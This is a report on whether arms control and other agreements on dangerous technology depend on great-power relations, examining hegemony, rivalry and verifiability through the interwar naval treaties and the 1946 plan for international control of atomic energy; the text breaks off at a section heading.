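# Does international cooperation on dangerous technology depend on the state of great-power relations?

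## The question, the rival answers and how history can test them

International agreements on dangerous technology commit governments to limiting the making, testing, sale or use of things that can do great harm beyond one country's borders. Nuclear weapons are the best-known subject, but others include nerve agents, gases that damage the ozone layer and, in talks between the United States and China since 2023, advanced artificial intelligence. Rival states often have the most to gain from such agreements and the most trouble reaching them, and scholars and officials disagree about what makes agreement possible. Some think that one dominant power has to organise the others. Others think that the rivals must first get on better. A third group thinks it depends on the technology itself, on whether both sides fear it and whether each can detect cheating by the other.

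Two events in the history of nuclear testing show how hard it is to choose between these views. The Cuban missile crisis of 16–28 October 1962 (TheCollector, *5 Events That Characterized Cold War Détente*) took the United States and the Soviet Union to the brink of nuclear war. Within ten months, in August 1963, the two governments signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. In 1999 the US Senate rejected a treaty that would have banned underground tests too. The Soviet Union had dissolved eight years earlier, and Cohen's *A Really Big Question* (2008), a history of ideas about the world economy, describes American economic primacy at the turn of the millennium as unquestioned. These outcomes are the opposite of what we would expect if agreement followed from calm relations or from American power.

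### The terms

Hegemony here means a period when one state has far more power than any other and can set rules, pay for them and pressure others to join. The standard example is the United States after the Second World War. Cohen puts its share of world output in 1950 at one-third, and its share of manufacturing in those years at nearly half.

Rivalry is a lasting contest in which each power treats the other as its main military or economic threat. The strategist Colin Gray described the United States and the Soviet Union this way in a 1982 essay, collected posthumously in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (Gray 2026). He wrote that each had named the other as its principal adversary and followed the other's arms programmes in almost desperate detail.

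Détente is a deliberate easing of tension between powers that remain rivals. The word comes from the French for slackening a bowstring (Poonkham 2016, *Détente Studies in Cold War International History*), and it became the usual name for the easing of US–Soviet tension from about 1969 to 1979. Neither side thought the rivalry was over. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, held that peaceful coexistence with the West would help revolutions elsewhere succeed.

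A binding agreement is a commitment that states accept as law, normally a ratified treaty, rather than a political pledge or joint statement. Membership matters as much as legal form. An inclusive agreement has the rival powers as members. An allied regime is an arrangement among friendly states aimed at a rival or at outsiders, such as a shared list of goods that the members will not sell them. Tension between great powers ought to make inclusive agreements harder and allied regimes easier, because a common enemy gives allies a reason to organise. A burst of allied export controls during a tense decade is therefore not evidence that rivals can cooperate when relations are bad.

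### The case for a dominant power

The argument from hegemony began with money and trade. Charles Kindleberger, an economist who had helped draft the Marshall Plan, argued in 1973 that the Great Depression went so deep because Britain could no longer steady the world economy and the United States would not. He thought the system needed "one stabilizer". As Cohen explains, a stable world economy is a public good, meaning that countries that pay nothing towards it still benefit, and their benefit leaves no less for anyone else. Each government is therefore tempted to let others pay. A dominant power can solve this problem by carrying more than its share, which for Kindleberger meant keeping its markets open, lending in bad years and supplying emergency cash in a crisis. Two political scientists, Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner, agreed that stability needs a dominant power but saw that power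 as self-interested. Their dominant state writes rules for its own benefit and can threaten to cut off trade or investment to make others share the cost.

Kindleberger wrote about lending and imports, but his theory can reasonably be extended in part to weapons. A world with few nuclear-armed states is also partly a public good, since a country gains from it whether or not it has signed anything, and a dominant power could pay for inspectors, protect states that give up a weapon and punish those that refuse. But the member whose signature matters most is usually the strongest rival, which can build the weapon itself and has much less to fear from losing trade or protection than a small state does. The theory may therefore work better for keeping weapons from third countries than for limiting the great powers.

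The evidence for hegemonic stability theory is mixed even in international economics, where the theory began. Krasner reviewed trade from 1820 to the 1970s and found that his argument explained only three of the six periods. The economic historian Barry Eichengreen compared the gold standard, the interwar years and the post-1945 monetary order, and found evidence for and against the theory. Cohen concludes that hegemony was neither necessary nor sufficient for stability.

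Robert Keohane, the political scientist who named hegemonic stability theory, was also a leading critic of it. In *After Hegemony* (1984), he accepted that American power had built the economic institutions of the post-war world but denied that they must collapse when that power declined. He called such institutions "regimes", meaning sets of rules and procedures around which governments' expectations settle, and argued that they are easier to maintain than to create. A regime can therefore survive in conditions under which no one could have founded it. Keohane also argued that the logic of public goods does not restrict leadership to one state, because a few large states can play the same role if each makes its contribution depend on the others'. If regimes are easier to maintain than to create, the date of an agreement is better evidence for testing the theory than how long it lasted.

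He and most of his colleagues took America's decline for granted in the 1980s, and in 2000 he conceded that the title of his book had been premature. Since specialists could misjudge American power while living through it, the boundaries of any period labelled "hegemony" or "after hegemony" should be treated as approximate.

### The case for good relations first

Gray (1992), in *House of Cards*, made the most uncompromising argument that political relations come first. He reviewed the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the US–Soviet missile talks from 1969 onwards, and concluded that arms control had never worked because it never could. He argued that states arm because they have a political quarrel, and that the quarrel also determines what they will give up. The readier they are to fight, the less interest they have in limits that would hurt them. Once the quarrel ends, neither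 side fears the other's weapons, so a treaty makes little difference. Gray called this the arms control paradox. Arms control, in his words, "is either impossible or unimportant" (quoted in Payne, 2020, *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*). Harold Brown, defence secretary under President Carter, was no follower of Gray's, but he too thought that the political relationship affected the success or failure of arms control much more than arms control affected the relationship.

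The National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia think tank that Gray helped to found, has applied the argument to present rivals. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) points out that the United States neither wants nor needs an arms treaty with Britain or France. It would want one with Russia and China, but Trachtenberg argues that neither will accept a limit that matters, because both aim to displace the United States as the leading power and see their military build-ups as the means. In August 2026 the institute published *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge 2026), a study of arms control going back to the 1920s. In the foreword, Keith Payne makes the milder claim that hostility frustrates arms control, which can progress when hostility eases.

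Payne's mild version and Gray's strict one need different tests. Payne's is a claim about frequency, so a count of agreements in good and bad years can support or weaken it. Gray's is much harder to test, because a treaty signed between enemies can always be dismissed as unimportant. Unless a critic defines importance beforehand, no case could count against it. A workable standard is whether the agreement made a state give up something that it had, was building or would probably have built.

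Gray's paradox also shows only that treaties achieve little between friends or between states on the eve of war. It explains much less about the relations in between. Keohane's book distinguishes harmony, where each side's selfish policy happens to suit the other, from cooperation, where governments adjust policies that would otherwise clash. Harmony needs no treaty, which is Gray's point about Britain and France, but cooperation happens only where there is conflict or the threat of it. Most pairs of rivals spend most of their time between friendship and the eve of war, where a treaty would be useful.

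Agreements may also depend on relations partly because governments choose to tie them together. Under a policy he called linkage, Henry Kissinger, who ran American diplomacy under President Nixon, made progress on arms limitation and trade depend on Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente*. Under a policy like that, arms talks will improve or worsen with the rest of the relationship, even if the nature of the weapons would have allowed a separate deal.

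### The case for looking at the technology

Most specialists quote the definition of arms control by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, two American strategists of the early nuclear age. It covers every form of "military cooperation between potential enemies" that aims to make war less likely, limit its violence if it comes, or cut the cost of preparing for it. On this definition, arms control normally takes place between hostile states. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, complain that analysts quote the definition and then forget it.

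Egel and Vaynman argue that states can and do negotiate without trusting each other to comply, but each government must judge that its rival also sees a benefit. The benefit might be a smaller risk of accidental war or an expensive weapon that neither side has to build. The parties also need to verify compliance, which is difficult because of what is now known as the transparency–security trade-off: inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also reveal secrets that weaken the inspected state. If a technology lets states avoid this problem, as satellites did for some weapons in the 1970s, governments that dislike each other can reach a deal. Otherwise, they may fail to reach one even when they share an interest.

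Egel and Vaynman conclude that agreements come in good times and bad. They cite the US–Soviet missile accords of 1972 and a US–Russian treaty of 2002 as examples from good times, and the 1987 treaty that abolished the two superpowers' ground-launched medium-range missiles as one from bad times. The last example is open to challenge. Negotiations began in a tense period, but relations were thawing by 1987, and a supporter of Gray would count the treaty as an agreement made in good times. Because the classification can depend on whether a case is dated by the start of talks or by the signature, an honest account has to give both dates.

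*What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020), a historian's essay, better supports the idea of a shared danger. Cameron reads the agreements of 1963, 1968 and 1972 largely as joint responses to things both superpowers feared, including a nuclear-armed West Germany, the spread of the bomb to poorer countries and unrest among their own allies. Yet on his account the worry about West Germany went back to the 1950s, and the test ban came only after failure in Cuba persuaded the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that confrontation was exhausted as a strategy, so a shared fear was not enough by itself. It is also easy to find a danger that the signatories shared after any successful treaty, so the technology argument's conditions explain a treaty only if an observer could have seen them before the signing.

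### Dividing up the years since 1945

Testing the three views requires a single timeline of great-power relations for every case. The one below follows Washington and Moscow, since their rivalry shaped most of the treaties discussed here. Its last two columns show what one would expect from a plain reading of the first two views.

| Years | Balance of power | Relations between Washington and Moscow | Inclusive agreement likely if it needs hegemony? | Likely if it needs good relations? |
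|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–49 | US atomic monopoly | Worsening | Yes | No |
| 1949–62 | Two nuclear powers, the US well ahead | High tension | Doubtful | No |
| 1963–68 | US nuclear lead shrinking | Partial thaw | No | Sometimes |
| 1969–79 | Rough parity in long-range missiles | Détente | No | Yes |
| 1980–85 | Rough parity | Renewed tension | No | No |
| 1985–91 | Soviet power failing | Thaw | Increasingly | Yes |
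| 1991–about 2014 | US predominance | Mostly workable | Yes | Yes |
| Since about 2014 | Competition with Russia and China | Renewed rivalry | No | No |

The years 1945–49 and 1969–79 are the most useful, because the two arguments predict opposite outcomes for them. The long period after 1991 is a poor test because American predominance coincided with tolerable relations, so a treaty signed then fits both arguments and a failure counts against both. The technology argument has no column because it implies no particular pattern by date. It predicts that agreements should come when a danger is shared and compliance can be checked.

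Historians would date several of these periods differently. Poonkham reports that most place détente between the late 1960s and 1979, but that some start it with the Cuban crisis of 1962, others with Stalin's death in 1953, and a few find an early version in the 1920s. Young and Kent, in a standard textbook, date "peaceful co-existence" from 1963 to 1971, détente from 1972 to 1980 and a "second" Cold War from 1981 to 1985. Siegelbaum, in *Détente*, writes that the relative cooperation faded from the mid-1970s and notes that many historians begin the second Cold War with Ronald Reagan's presidency in 1981. Jacobin's *The Way We Understand the Cold War Is Wrong* (2025) makes the most radical proposal, arguing that the whole Cold War ended in 1963, and acknowledges that very few agree.

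Moving some of these dates would change the verdict on a case. If détente began in 1962, the 1963 test ban was a product of good relations. If it began in 1969, the ban belongs to a period when relations had only partly improved, and which also included the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. A 1953 start makes the term too broad to be useful, because détente would then include the Berlin ultimatums of 1958 and 1961 and the Cuban crisis. The 2014 date marks Russia's seizure of Crimea, after which, as Trachtenberg notes, the US Congress severely restricted contacts between the two countries' armed forces. China needs separate dates, since its opening to the United States came in 1972 and no single event ended the easier relations that followed.

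### Two traps in the evidence

The first problem is circular evidence. Historians call the 1970s a time of détente largely because the superpowers signed arms agreements. Raymond Garthoff, a diplomat and historian of the period, called the missile talks "the flagship of détente". If the treaties are the proof of good relations, good relations will always seem to have produced the treaties. For example, the Cold War website of the University of North Carolina (UNC) dates détente from the late 1960s but lists the test ban of 1963 among the treaties that détente led to. Siegelbaum is more careful, and observes that the agreements "themselves need to be explained", whether by leaders' calculations, unforeseen events or the initiatives of other countries.

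Negotiations are not reliable evidence of good relations. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, the historian John Maurer distinguishes three aims that governments have in arms control negotiations: to reduce weapons and the influence of those who profit from them, to make a surprise attack less tempting, and to gain an advantage over the other side. A state pursuing the third aim may push hard for a treaty because it expects the rivalry to last.

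Dating great-power relations by evidence other than agreements avoids circular reasoning. President Nixon offered Moscow an era of negotiation in his inaugural address of January 1969, before there was any missile treaty. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 and the American-led boycott of the Moscow Olympics that followed mark a worsening of relations, as Russia's seizure of Crimea does in 2014. The 1963 dividing line is the weakest, because the test ban is itself the best-known sign of the thaw, and the independent evidence is mainly Khrushchev's change of mind after the Cuban missile crisis.

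The other mistake is to study only the treaties that exist. Someone who finds that most signed agreements date from friendly years has learned nothing about the friendly years in which talks failed, and may overlook why a few talks succeeded among enemies. *Arms Control Optimism and Great Power Competition* (Coletta 2024) argues that American officials do something like this in tense times, when they make friendly relations a precondition without reflecting enough on the historical record. Krasner's study of trade is a better model because he included every period from 1820, even though his theory fit only half of them.

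Failures and unexpected successes matter because the rival arguments, in their strict form, are claims about what agreement requires. One important treaty between hostile powers is enough to show that good relations are not strictly necessary. One failure under American predominance shows that predominance does not guarantee success, though the treaty might have done even worse without it.

This report tests the claims against seven histories that could show them to be wrong. Under the naval limits of 1922–1936, great powers agreed and then fell out before nuclear weapons existed. The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy dates from the US nuclear monopoly, when hegemony should have helped most. The nuclear test bans and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons span both a crisis and a period of predominance. The limits on nuclear missiles from 1964 to 2026 come closest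 to a controlled comparison, because the two parties stay the same while their relations swing between extremes. Biological and chemical weapons allow a comparison between two technologies that governments have found unequally hard to check. Acid rain, ozone and climate change involve few military secrets, so they help to separate the effects of rivalry from an ordinary reluctance to pay. Export controls, from the Western embargo of the Cold War to present limits on AI chips, are included because they are mostly regimes among allies, for which the expectations are reversed.

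Counting treaties by decade can show how often states reach agreement in each kind of period, which cases picked for contrast cannot. But a count gives a minor protocol the same weight as a ban on a whole class of weapons.

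## Naval limits between the world wars, 1922–1936

In 1922 the leading naval powers agreed by treaty to stop building battleships, the most expensive weapons of the age. They had never done this before, and they did it without the threat of nuclear war. Gray cited the naval treaties as part of his evidence that arms control cannot work. The treaties are also hard to reconcile with the argument that cooperation requires a dominant power, because several great powers agreed to them and none dominated the rest.

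### The race after 1918

The First World War removed Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia from the front rank of naval powers, but the victors kept building warships. Congress had approved a programme that a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute describes as the largest naval expansion in American history. Japan's parliament had voted for a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, which were faster but had thinner armour. According to Fanning's *Peace and Disarmament* (1994), Japanese naval spending rose from $85 million in 1917 to $245 million in 1921.

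Britain still had the biggest fleet, but many of its ships were nearly obsolete, and its economy shrank by 9.7 per cent in 1921, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Tadashi Nakatani, in 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021), argues that the worst outcome for Britain was a continued naval race, in which the Royal Navy could hope only for third place. Parity with the United States was better, especially if the deal left out cruisers, the smaller ships that guarded the empire's sea routes.

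The American and Japanese navies each regarded the other as its most likely enemy. Japanese planners expected to fight close to home and calculated that they needed 70 per cent of American strength to win. The Americans broadly agreed, so they asked for a ratio that would hold Japan to 60 per cent. American admirals also wanted to end the alliance that Britain and Japan had formed in 1902. President Warren Harding mainly wanted a popular success that would unite his party.

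Of the three powers, the United States came closest to dominance. It alone could afford a naval race, and Harding meant to use that advantage. He told his secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, that they would talk sweetly at first and that if the others refused, "we'll say 'God damn you, it's a race!'" But according to Fanning, Hughes realised that the American public would not pay for a large building programme, so the threat was partly a bluff. Kindleberger complained that the interwar United States had the means to lead but would not. In naval matters it took the initiative and applied some pressure, but it could not dictate terms to Britain and had to make concessions to win Japan's consent.

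### The Washington treaty

Hughes opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921 by proposing that the three navies scrap 66 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) totalling 1,878,043 tons, a plan that Associated Press' *Hughes Thrills Arms Delegates* (1921) called more drastic than any advocate of disarmament had dared hope. He also proposed a "naval holiday" of at least ten years, during which no new capital ships would be built. In the speech, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), he argued that governments had to end the competition at once because they could not regulate it, since one programme always led to another. Each navy's share would depend on its existing strength, measured by the tonnage of its capital ships.

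Japan held out for 70 per cent of American capital-ship tonnage. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's cables, which confirmed that Japan would accept 60 per cent in return for limits on Pacific bases. Under Article XIX of the treaty, the United States, Britain and Japan promised to build no new bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. This improved Japan's chances in the battle that both navies were planning for, because an American fleet crossing the ocean would have no strong forward base at which to resupply. Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and chief delegate, overruled his protesting officers because he believed Japan needed good relations with America and sounder finances. One of them, Vice Admiral Kato Kanji, declared that war with America had begun that day.

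The five powers signed the treaty on 6 February 1922. The table gives their ceilings, as published by His Majesty's Stationery Office in *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), and the heavy cruiser limits that three of them accepted in London in 1930, as listed by the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2019).

| Limit | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
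| Capital ships, 1922 (tons) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers, 1922 (tons) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Heavy cruisers, 1930 (ships) | 18 | 15 | 12 | none | none |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. With a few listed exceptions, no signatory could start building one for ten years from the date of Hughes's speech. The treaty named the ships that each navy had to scrap. Navies had six months from the treaty's entry into force to make these ships useless for war, partly by removing their guns and ammunition, and eighteen months to finish scrapping them.

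Thirteen of the ships on the American scrapping list and six on the Japanese list were still under construction, so the treaty passes the test of making states give up something they had or were building. But each power could convert two condemned hulls into aircraft carriers, and the American and Japanese navies both did so. Competition also moved into cruisers, which the treaty limited in size but not in number. Fanning repeats a joke of the time that the race had slowed from "a fast gallop to a slow trot". Even so, naval budgets fell sharply over the next five years.

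It is harder to say whether good relations came first. Before the conference, some commentators wanted to settle the disputes over China and the Pacific before discussing arms, and others wanted the opposite order. Hughes insisted on negotiating both together. In December 1921, eight weeks before the naval treaty, the United States, Britain, France and Japan signed a pact to respect one another's Pacific islands, and its ratification would end the Anglo-Japanese alliance. A nine-power treaty on China followed in February. The political agreements and the arms limits each made the other easier to accept. This gives some support to Gray's view that politics determines what states will give up, but the powers did not need good relations before they could agree to limit arms.

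### Why ships needed no inspectors

The Washington treaty did not provide for inspection. Each government had to tell the others when it laid down a replacement ship and how large the ship would be, and the others could check these reports only by their own means. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) calls this a closed deal, meaning a limit that the parties check only from outside. An open deal relies on inspectors or other cooperation from the state under inspection. The paper explains the pattern of interwar success and failure by the transparency–security trade-off, which it also models formally.

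A battleship was enormous, took years to build and usually sat in an open yard during construction, where any spy or journalist could see it. In 1921 the Admiralty expected to hear before long of any battleship or submarine under construction, and a French delegate made the same point about laying a keel. British naval staff wrote in 1932 that "there can be no real doubt as to the facts" on numbers of ships and size of guns. Spies could miss a ship slightly over its permitted weight, but the Admiralty thought any large excess would be discovered. Because building was so slow, a government that caught a rival cheating would also have time to respond.

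Soldiers and aircraft were harder to limit than warships. A country with conscription could call up trained men at short notice, and British officials wrote that they had to treat every German of military age as a potential soldier. French conscription worried them too, because the conscripts included mechanics from every trade who could staff an air force in an emergency. Aircraft were an early dual-use technology, meaning one with both civilian and military uses. Factories that made airliners could switch to bombers, and American officials ruled out a direct limit on military aircraft because nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended.

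Inspectors could have solved much of this. Under the Treaty of Versailles, Allied officials had supervised disarmament in Germany, and both the British and the French thought the system had worked. France would accept no limit on land or air forces without similar inspections. Britain refused them, for reasons recorded in its internal papers from 1932 and 1933. The Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover that some stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that rigorous inspection would show the French that the promise was worthless.

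This is strong evidence, because officials wrote it for one another and had no reason to disguise their motives. It also shows that the trade-off does not depend on hostility, since Britain most wanted to hide its weakness from a friendly country. American officials had the more ordinary worry that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about the defences of the Philippines.

Coe and Vaynman's comparison of ships with armies does not fully separate the effects of technology from those of political relations. Land limits came up at Washington in 1921 among the same delegations that limited battleships, and got nowhere. But the army that France feared was Germany's, and the organisers had not invited Germany. The main quarrel over land forces was different from the rivalry at sea and more bitter, so the failure to limit armies probably had political causes as well as technical ones.

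### Geneva and London

Easy checking did not guarantee a deal either. In 1927 the United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva to extend the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Spies could count these ships too, and a war between Britain and the United States was hard to imagine, but the talks failed, chiefly because those two countries could not agree about cruisers. Britain wanted 70 for its sea routes, while the American navy wanted fewer, larger ones that could cross the Pacific. An American admiral threatened the Japanese with an arms race backed by his country's "unlimited wealth", to no effect. The leaders of the three countries had staked little on success and did nothing to rescue the talks.

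Three years later, after the stock market crash of 1929, governments sent senior politicians to London to look for savings. The treaty of April 1930 extended the battleship holiday to the end of 1936. The United States, Britain and Japan also accepted limits on their smaller warships, but France and Italy did not. Japan got 69.75 per cent of American strength in these classes overall but only about 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. To soften this, the Americans agreed not to finish the last of their heavy cruisers until 1938, so that Japan would have 72 per cent of American heavy cruiser strength in 1935.

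Kato Kanji, by then chief of the naval staff, fought the compromise until Emperor Hirohito told the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, to make every effort to conclude a treaty. Six weeks after Hamaguchi won final approval for the treaty, a gunman shot him, and he died months later. Over the next few years, Kato's faction drove the treaty's supporters out of positions of influence in the navy.

### Hostility or the ratios

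Japan's army invaded Manchuria, in north-eastern China, in 1931, and Japan then left the League of Nations. In the next round of naval talks, its delegates demanded a "common upper limit", meaning equal fleets for the three powers. When the others refused, Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. Under the treaty's terms, one member's withdrawal ended it for everyone two years after notice. The Japanese delegation walked out of a last conference in London on 15 January 1936, and the limits of 1922 and 1930 lapsed at the end of that year.

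Japan's stated reason was the ratios. Ambassador Saito wrote in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government's basic policy was to end the ratio system and that it had no intention of enlarging its navy. Hull (1934), the American secretary of state, replied in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that nations were entitled to equal security, not to equal armaments. A fleet as large as America's would have given Japan superiority in its own waters, because the United States had two oceans to guard.

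Grew (1934), the American ambassador in Tokyo, saw another motive. In his despatch *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, he wrote that he believed Japan had based its naval policy on the assumption that the United States would never build all the ships the treaties allowed. While that was true, Japan's 60 per cent ratio on paper was higher in practice. Then President Roosevelt took office in 1933 and within about a year persuaded Congress to approve more than a hundred new ships. The treaties became a worse bargain for Japan even though their terms had not changed. In January 1936 a Japanese spokesman said that American building up to the treaty limits "causes uneasiness in Japan", according to the press report *Naval Policy* (Papers Past).

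This cannot be the whole explanation, because leaving the treaty put Japan at a greater disadvantage by freeing the richer United States to build as much as it liked. Hamaguchi had warned in 1930 that Japan could not win a race. Grew, noting that the army and navy already took about 47 per cent of the national budget, predicted that Tokyo would compromise once it saw that Washington was serious. He was wrong, perhaps because of the conditions he described in his own despatch, which included plots to assassinate ministers, a navy eager to match the army's exploits in Manchuria, and armed forces capable of dragging the government into national suicide.

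Japanese naval officers resented the treaty limits before relations with the other powers turned hostile. Kato Kanji denounced the 60 per cent ratio in 1922, and the crisis over the London treaty came more than a year before the invasion of Manchuria. A navy minister overruled the admirals in 1922, and the prime minister and the emperor did so in 1930, but by the mid-1930s no politician dared to. This shift of power towards the military had also produced the invasion, so it is misleading to treat bad relations as an outside cause of the treaty's end, when both had a common cause inside Japan. Coe and Vaynman, whose theory is about monitoring, also attribute the end of the naval treaties to political change in Japan and Germany, not to a failure of monitoring.

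Enthusiasm for naval limits had faded in London and Washington too. According to the Naval Institute's history, economists in the 1920s thought that cutting arms spending would bring prosperity, but by the mid-1930s governments had found that building warships created jobs. Roosevelt sent an admiral and a diplomat to the last conference, whereas the 1930 delegation had included cabinet secretaries.

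Still, the limits outlasted good relations among the powers. The Washington treaty was in force for more than thirteen years, the last five of them after the invasion of Manchuria. Those years fit Keohane's point that regimes are easier to maintain than to create, since no one could have negotiated such a treaty in 1932. Japan left by the procedure it had agreed to. As late as the summer of 1936, the three governments were corresponding about the tonnage each could retain under the London treaty, as the U.S. State Department's *Retention of naval tonnage* shows.

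The United States, Britain and France signed a new naval treaty in March 1936 without Japan, so it could not restrain the main rival in the Pacific. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) reports that Japan started two 25,000-ton aircraft carriers in 1937 and 1938, and that the US Congress authorised another carrier in 1938 because other powers had already exceeded the old limits.

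## The failed plan for international control of atomic energy, 1946

For four years after August 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs. It also had the world's largest economy. In 1946 it proposed that an international authority take over the dangerous parts of the atomic industry in every country, and offered to give up its bombs once the system was working. If a dominant power makes cooperation possible, this offer should have had an unusually good chance. The Soviet Union rejected it, carried on with its own programme and tested a bomb in August 1949.

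### An authority to own the industry

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. A month later Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. To prepare the American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which gave the detailed work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, head of a federal electricity agency, and their leading scientist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Their study, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues 1946), is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

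The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium mines, the refineries and the plants producing bomb material, and would do all research on atomic explosives. National governments could run only the safer activities, under licence. The scheme was practicable because nobody could make a bomb without uranium. The report rejected the obvious alternative, in which governments would promise not to make bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. Plants that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so an inspector would have to judge what a government meant to do with them. Under the proposed scheme, cheating would be easier to recognise, because any dangerous plant that did not belong to the Authority would be illegal, whatever its purpose.

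The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would hold all of them if the system collapsed. Part of the scheme relied on "denaturing" uranium to make it useless for bombs but still good for power, which the consultants wrongly thought was technically possible.

The report was more cautious about what the United States would give up. In its covering letter, Acheson's committee estimated that a capable country would need five years to build a bomb, and that the information needed just to discuss the plan might save it up to a year. The United States would therefore share its knowledge with the Authority in stages, ending with how to build the bomb. The committee also noted that the plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. The report proposed no punishment for violators. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information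 office, the consultants deliberately left this out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union.

### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) write that his reasons for rewriting the report included vanity and a wish to reduce the risk to the United States and protect private industry.

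In his speech to the UN commission on 14 June 1946, printed as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and said that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to protect itself. He justified this by arguing that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when an adequate system of control was in effective operation.

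Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order of the steps. States would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks, and a UN committee would then monitor compliance.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report, March 1946 | Baruch, June 1946 | Gromyko, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the international body | Owns mines and all dangerous plants | Owns or manages dangerous plants, inspects and licenses the rest | One committee for exchanging information, one for compliance |
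| Early steps | Staged disclosure, then control of raw materials | Survey of the world's uranium and thorium | Ban on making and using the bomb |
| End of American bombs | At a late stage, with no date | Once control works | Within three months of the treaty's entry into force |
| Punishment | Not specified | Fixed penalties, with no veto | Left to each country's own laws |
| Security Council veto | Not discussed | Abolished for atomic violations | Kept |

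The American and Soviet delegations spent much of the summer arguing about the veto, which several American critics thought was beside the point. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, observed that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they liked, even by going to war, and a veto could not stop them. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann made similar objections. But the veto mattered to the Soviet government because the United States and its allies dominated the UN, and a control body working inside Soviet territory without a veto would have answered to them. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any such body to be American in reality.

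On 30 December the commission adopted its report, which included Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that Gromyko again objected to the loss of the veto and was expected to oppose the plan in the Security Council, where he could block it.

The vote supports the doubt about applying Kindleberger's theory to weapons. The United States won over nearly every government present, but not its strongest rival, which it wanted to stop from building a bomb.

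### Two governments that wanted the bomb

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that more than one cause was enough to produce it. The dates help to rank the causes. Stalin launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, four months before he agreed to the UN commission and ten months before Baruch's speech, so Baruch's terms cannot have caused that decision. Any plan would have had to persuade Stalin to reverse it. He seems to have feared neither the bomb's effects nor an arms race, and he thought he could catch up or compensate with conventional forces.

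Forty years later, Gromyko said he was sure that Stalin would never have abandoned the Soviet bomb project, and that Stalin knew Truman would keep the American bomb. A diplomat's late recollection is usually weak evidence, but this one is more credible than most because Gromyko was conceding that the ban he had proposed in 1946 had no chance.

He was largely right about Washington too. American forces had shrunk since the war and could not have held Europe against a Soviet invasion, so many officials regarded the bomb as indispensable. They also expected the American monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1948 that comparing Soviet industry with American was "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". He believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and could not use low-grade uranium. On Zaidi and Dafoe's account, the administration had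 lost any hope of international control by the middle of 1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda. Meanwhile, the United States kept building bombs. The world had fewer than 20 in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949, nearly all of them American.

Some historians go further and think that Baruch designed his plan as propaganda from the start. That does not fit the people who wrote the original report, who by every indication believed that it could work but had little say after March 1946.

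Dominance therefore seems to have made agreement harder. A government that expects to stay ahead for a decade or more has little reason to make concessions for a treaty. Kindleberger's kind of leader is supposed to bear more than its share of the burden, but the United States asked its rival to make concessions first. A dominant power can also apply pressure, which against the Soviet Union meant threatening war. Several American generals favoured a preventive attack, and in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving Moscow a choice between the Baruch Plan and atomic bombing. Truman's government neither attacked nor issued an ultimatum, because the public was tired of war and officials were too confident of their lead to think it necessary.

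### The order of the steps

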